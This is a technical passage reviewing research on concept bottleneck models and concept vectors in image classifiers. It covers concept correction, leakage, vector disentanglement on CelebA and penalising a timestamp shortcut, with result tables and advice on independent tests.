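Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared an adapted version of this design with a joint bottleneck trained from the start, an ordinary network, and a copy of that network fine-tuned to respond to concept corrections. The table shows the AUROC of the final answer before anyone corrects a concept, averaged over ten runs. The animal dataset has 37,322 photographs of 50 species, with 85 attributes as concepts.

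| Data | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network | Bottleneck from the start | Bottleneck built afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 | 0.707 |
| Animals | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 | 0.801 |

The synthetic results varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so the differences among them are weak evidence. On X-rays the variation was below 0.01, and the bottleneck built afterwards was clearly more accurate than the one trained from the start.

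Training on concept labels made the concepts easier to detect on synthetic data, but results on X-rays were mixed. On X-rays, the bottleneck trained from the start detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.743 for linear probes on the ordinary network. It did improve average precision, which gives more weight to the top-ranked cases, from 0.170 to 0.224. On the synthetic data, concept training raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.837, so it made information available that linear probes could not find in the ordinary network.

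On X-rays, correcting the bottleneck built afterwards by entering true concept values improved its answers slightly, left them unchanged or made them worse, and adding the side channel did not fix this. Corrections also made its answers worse on a version of the synthetic data in which the answer depended on 90 further concepts that the models never received. Laguna and colleagues suspect that leakage is the cause.

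In 2025 experiments, Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary bottlenecks trained from the start may also make more errors when a user corrects several concepts. They too attribute this to leakage. Their own models, trained with a penalty on extra information, responded best when users corrected only some of the concepts and the penalty was low or moderate.

Developers can also improve a bottleneck model that is already trained. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance matrix, which describes how concept predictions vary together, so that correcting one concept can update related ones. With 112 bird attributes and no corrections, the modified model predicted concepts and answers more accurately than a model trained with a covariance matrix from the start. With corrections, a version of the modified model that had been trained on them needed about 20 before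 its answers were more accurate than the other model's, and its concept predictions were less accurate. The other model had not been trained on corrections, so this comparison favoured the modified one.

### Correcting concepts in an ordinary network

A user can even correct concepts in a network that has no bottleneck. Laguna and colleagues fit a probe *q* to a layer's activations *z*. When the user supplies concept values *c*′, they search for a new activation *z*′ that minimises

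λ L<sub>concept</sub>(*q*(*z*′), *c*′) + distance(*z*, *z*′),

and pass it to the later layers. The first term makes the probe agree with the user, and the second keeps the change small. With a linear probe, a single concept and ordinary distance, *z*′ lies along the probe's weight vector. The method then amounts to steering with a separate strength for each input, in the direction that Pahde and colleagues found less accurate than the difference of means.

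To make the network respond better, Laguna and colleagues keep the probe and the earlier layers fixed. They train the later layers to give the right answer from *z*′ after setting a random half of the concepts to their true values. This training therefore changes only how the network uses the concepts, not how it represents them. The next table shows the results of entering true values at test time.

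| Data | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network | Bottleneck from the start | Bottleneck built afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all concepts listed | Some improvement | About as good as the bottleneck from the start | Large improvement | Slightly less responsive than the fine-tuned network |
| Synthetic, concepts missing | Improves and beats the bottleneck from the start | Improves more | Worse than the ordinary network | Corrections do harm |
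| Animals | Improves | Best | Responds well | Responds well |
| Chest X-rays | No improvement | Best | Worse than the fine-tuned network | Slight gain, no gain or a loss |

The X-ray result is striking because the true concept values almost determine the answer, yet the ordinary network could not use them. The network has to decide whether an X-ray shows any finding, and the 13 concepts are 12 findings, such as a fracture or pneumonia, and the presence of medical devices. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network relies less on these concepts than networks for simpler tasks do.

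The edits themselves may also have failed. On synthetic data, many edited activations lay outside the normal range when λ was 0.4, and the main experiments used 0.8. The results also depend on how distance is measured. Correct values raised the ordinary network's AUROC on animals with ordinary distance, but slightly lowered it with distance measured by angle. An edit that does not help is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a concept.

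The fine-tuned network's success has the opposite problem. Its later layers were trained to read true concept values from edited activations, and the test used the same probe and the same kind of edit on new inputs. The result shows that the network *can* use these values when they are edited in, but it may still rely on something else when its activations are left unedited.

For comparison, Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the network with an ordinary concept loss. On synthetic data, this raised concept detection from 0.716 to 0.784, but they report that corrections helped this copy less than the network that had not been fine-tuned.

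Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with robot classifiers. A probabilistic bottleneck labeled every robot a Glorp, which was right 87.5% of the time. Correcting one concept per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%, but the same correction raised a standard bottleneck's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. They explain that the probabilistic model replaces a corrected concept with a vector learned only for detecting that concept.

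Fine-tuning needs few concept labels. On synthetic data, it still worked with 0.5% of the original validation set. A bottleneck trained from the start on equally few examples did worse, but it had no other training data, whereas the fine-tuned network had already learned the task from the full training set.

### Separating correlated vectors

Whitening separates concept axes during training. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same with vectors from a finished network. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labels such as "beard" and "necktie". Both occur mostly in pictures of men, so their difference-of-means vectors overlap.

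The researchers fit all the vectors together and add the penalty

α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²,

where the rows of *C* are the concept vectors and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

In the example of the 20 photographs, the difference of means is (1, 0.8) for "horse" and (0.8, 1) for "pasture", with a cosine of 0.98. The closest pair of perpendicular vectors of length 1 is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the true directions. The correction works here because the true directions are perpendicular and the correlation distorts both equally. But a network may represent "beard" and "mustache" in directions only 60 degrees apart, since both are facial hair. Making two correct vectors perpendicular would turn each one 15 degrees away from its true direction.

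In VGG16 and ResNet18, the concept vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular within 300 passes through the data. Their average AUROC for detecting the concepts usually rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value. In VGG16, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". When the researchers started from random vectors instead, penalty weights between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors with slightly better detection than no penalty. Much larger weights ruined detection.

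Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for whether a vector points in the right direction. This is risky because Pahde and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that the vectors that detected concepts best were not the closest to the true direction. Pairs of generated birds that differ in one body part would allow a direct check of a vector's direction.

Tests that use the vectors to change a model's output are more convincing. In an image generator, adding the original "necktie" vector also put mustaches and glasses on some faces, and the separated vector mostly avoided this. The researchers also trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair on pictures with artificial timestamps, which appeared on 40% of the blond examples and 0.5% of the others. White boxes often appeared with the timestamps. Subtracting the original timestamp vector from the activations made the network slightly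 more robust to timestamps but much less accurate on clean pictures. With the separated vector, the network did well on pictures with and without timestamps.

The method needs labels for every concept it should separate, including the white box here. The study compares the separated vectors only with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show whether whitening during training would have worked better.

### Training against a concept vector

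A developer who finds a shortcut such as a timestamp can also fine-tune the network to stop using it. Pahde and colleagues tested a method that adds the penalty

(∇*g*(*h*)·*v*)²

to the training loss, where *g* is the output of the later layers and *v* is the timestamp vector. This is the square of the sensitivity *S* on which the TCAV score depends, so the measuring tool becomes a training target.

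They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset and fine-tuned several networks with different vectors. They then tested the networks on clean pictures and on pictures that *all* had a timestamp, measured how much of the evidence for the output came from the timestamp's location, and computed a TCAV score along the true timestamp direction. The last column shows how far this score is from the neutral value of 0.5.

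| Network | Penalised vector | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, all with timestamp | Evidence from timestamp | TCAV distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 82% | 28% | 62% | 0.14 |
| VGG16 | Linear classifier (SVM) | 81% | 36% | 55% | 0.10 |
| VGG16 | Difference of means | 80% | 69% | 26% | 0.10 |
| ResNet50 | None | 85% | 51% | 46% | 0.04 |
| ResNet50 | Linear classifier (SVM) | 85% | 68% | 40% | 0.04 |
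| ResNet50 | Difference of means | 84% | 71% | 37% | 0.03 |
| Vision Transformer | None | 88% | 67% | 15% | 0.25 |
| Vision Transformer | Linear classifier (SVM) | 87% | 61% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Vision Transformer | Difference of means | 88% | 73% | 16% | 0.25 |

In VGG16, penalising the difference of means raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 28% to 69%. That was 11 points below the accuracy on clean pictures, so the network still relied somewhat on the shortcut. In the Vision Transformer, penalising the classifier's vector made the problem worse.

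The TCAV scores would have been misleading on their own. Each penalty left VGG16 at a distance of 0.10, but its accuracy with timestamps was 36% under one and 69% under the other. The original ResNet50 looked nearly neutral at 0.04, but timestamps lowered its accuracy by 34 points.

These TCAV scores use the true direction. Measuring sensitivity along the penalised vector instead would be even less informative. Suppose that a timestamp moves the activation by (1, 0), but the extracted vector is (0.6, 0.8). The later layers compute a score with weights (1, 0), so adding the timestamp raises the score by 1, and the sensitivity along the extracted vector is 0.6. The smallest weight change that brings this sensitivity to zero gives weights of (0.64, −0.48). Measuring again along the same vector would then suggest complete success, but adding a timestamp still raises the score by 0.64. The network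 now also responds to whatever the second neuron represents.

If fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, the network can end up encoding the timestamp along a different direction while the old vector stays the same. More generally, a network's score on a probe can improve without any change in its behaviour. After training against a probe, a good score on it mainly shows that training reduced the probe's loss.

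### Independent evidence

A useful test after concept training differs from the training in the way that matters for the claim being tested. The table gives examples from the studies above.

| Training target | Test that mostly repeats it | More independent test |
|---|---|---|
| High values on an assigned axis | New crops from the same collection | The same objects in whole scenes, with labels from other annotators |
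| Right answers after edits with one probe | More edits with that probe | Edits with a newly fitted probe, or changes to the pictures themselves |
| Perpendicular concept vectors | The cosines between them | Removing one concept and checking the effect on the others |
| Low sensitivity to a timestamp vector | Sensitivity along that vector | Accuracy when every picture has a timestamp |

New test data help most when they break a correlation present in the training data. If a model's "horse" concept actually detects pasture, images of horses on beaches and of empty pastures would reveal the error, but more images of horses on pasture would not. New annotators can also reveal labelling mistakes that appear in both the training data and the original test data.

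A researcher should also fit a new probe after training, preferably of a different type. If training penalised a linear classifier's vector, the researcher could compute a difference of means and fit a nonlinear probe. A nonlinear probe may find a concept that linear probes can no longer detect. But if it is trained on the same biased labels, it can make the same mistake as the original probe.

Interventions test whether a network uses a concept. Those that change the input are the most independent of the training vector, because a researcher can paste a timestamp onto a picture without knowing where the network represents timestamps. With a bottleneck, a researcher can enter right or wrong concept values, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does on bird photographs. Its proposed bottleneck gained almost as much from true values as a standard one did, and lost more from false values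 than a concept embedding model did. This fits the idea that less information bypasses the concepts in the proposed bottleneck. But the paper notes that a larger bottleneck capacity could also explain the result, and that responsiveness does not directly measure leakage.

Finally, a comparison should include a control network with the same architecture, data and amount of training, but no concept loss. Otherwise, a researcher could credit the concepts with an improvement that came from further training. On the skin lesions, the whitened network had a balanced accuracy of 72.26%, compared with 71.65% for the ordinary one, and Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening itself may have helped by acting as a regulariser. A second control could test this by keeping the whitening but rotating the axes towards randomly labelled pictures. If it performed equally well, the improvement would not depend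 on the named concepts.
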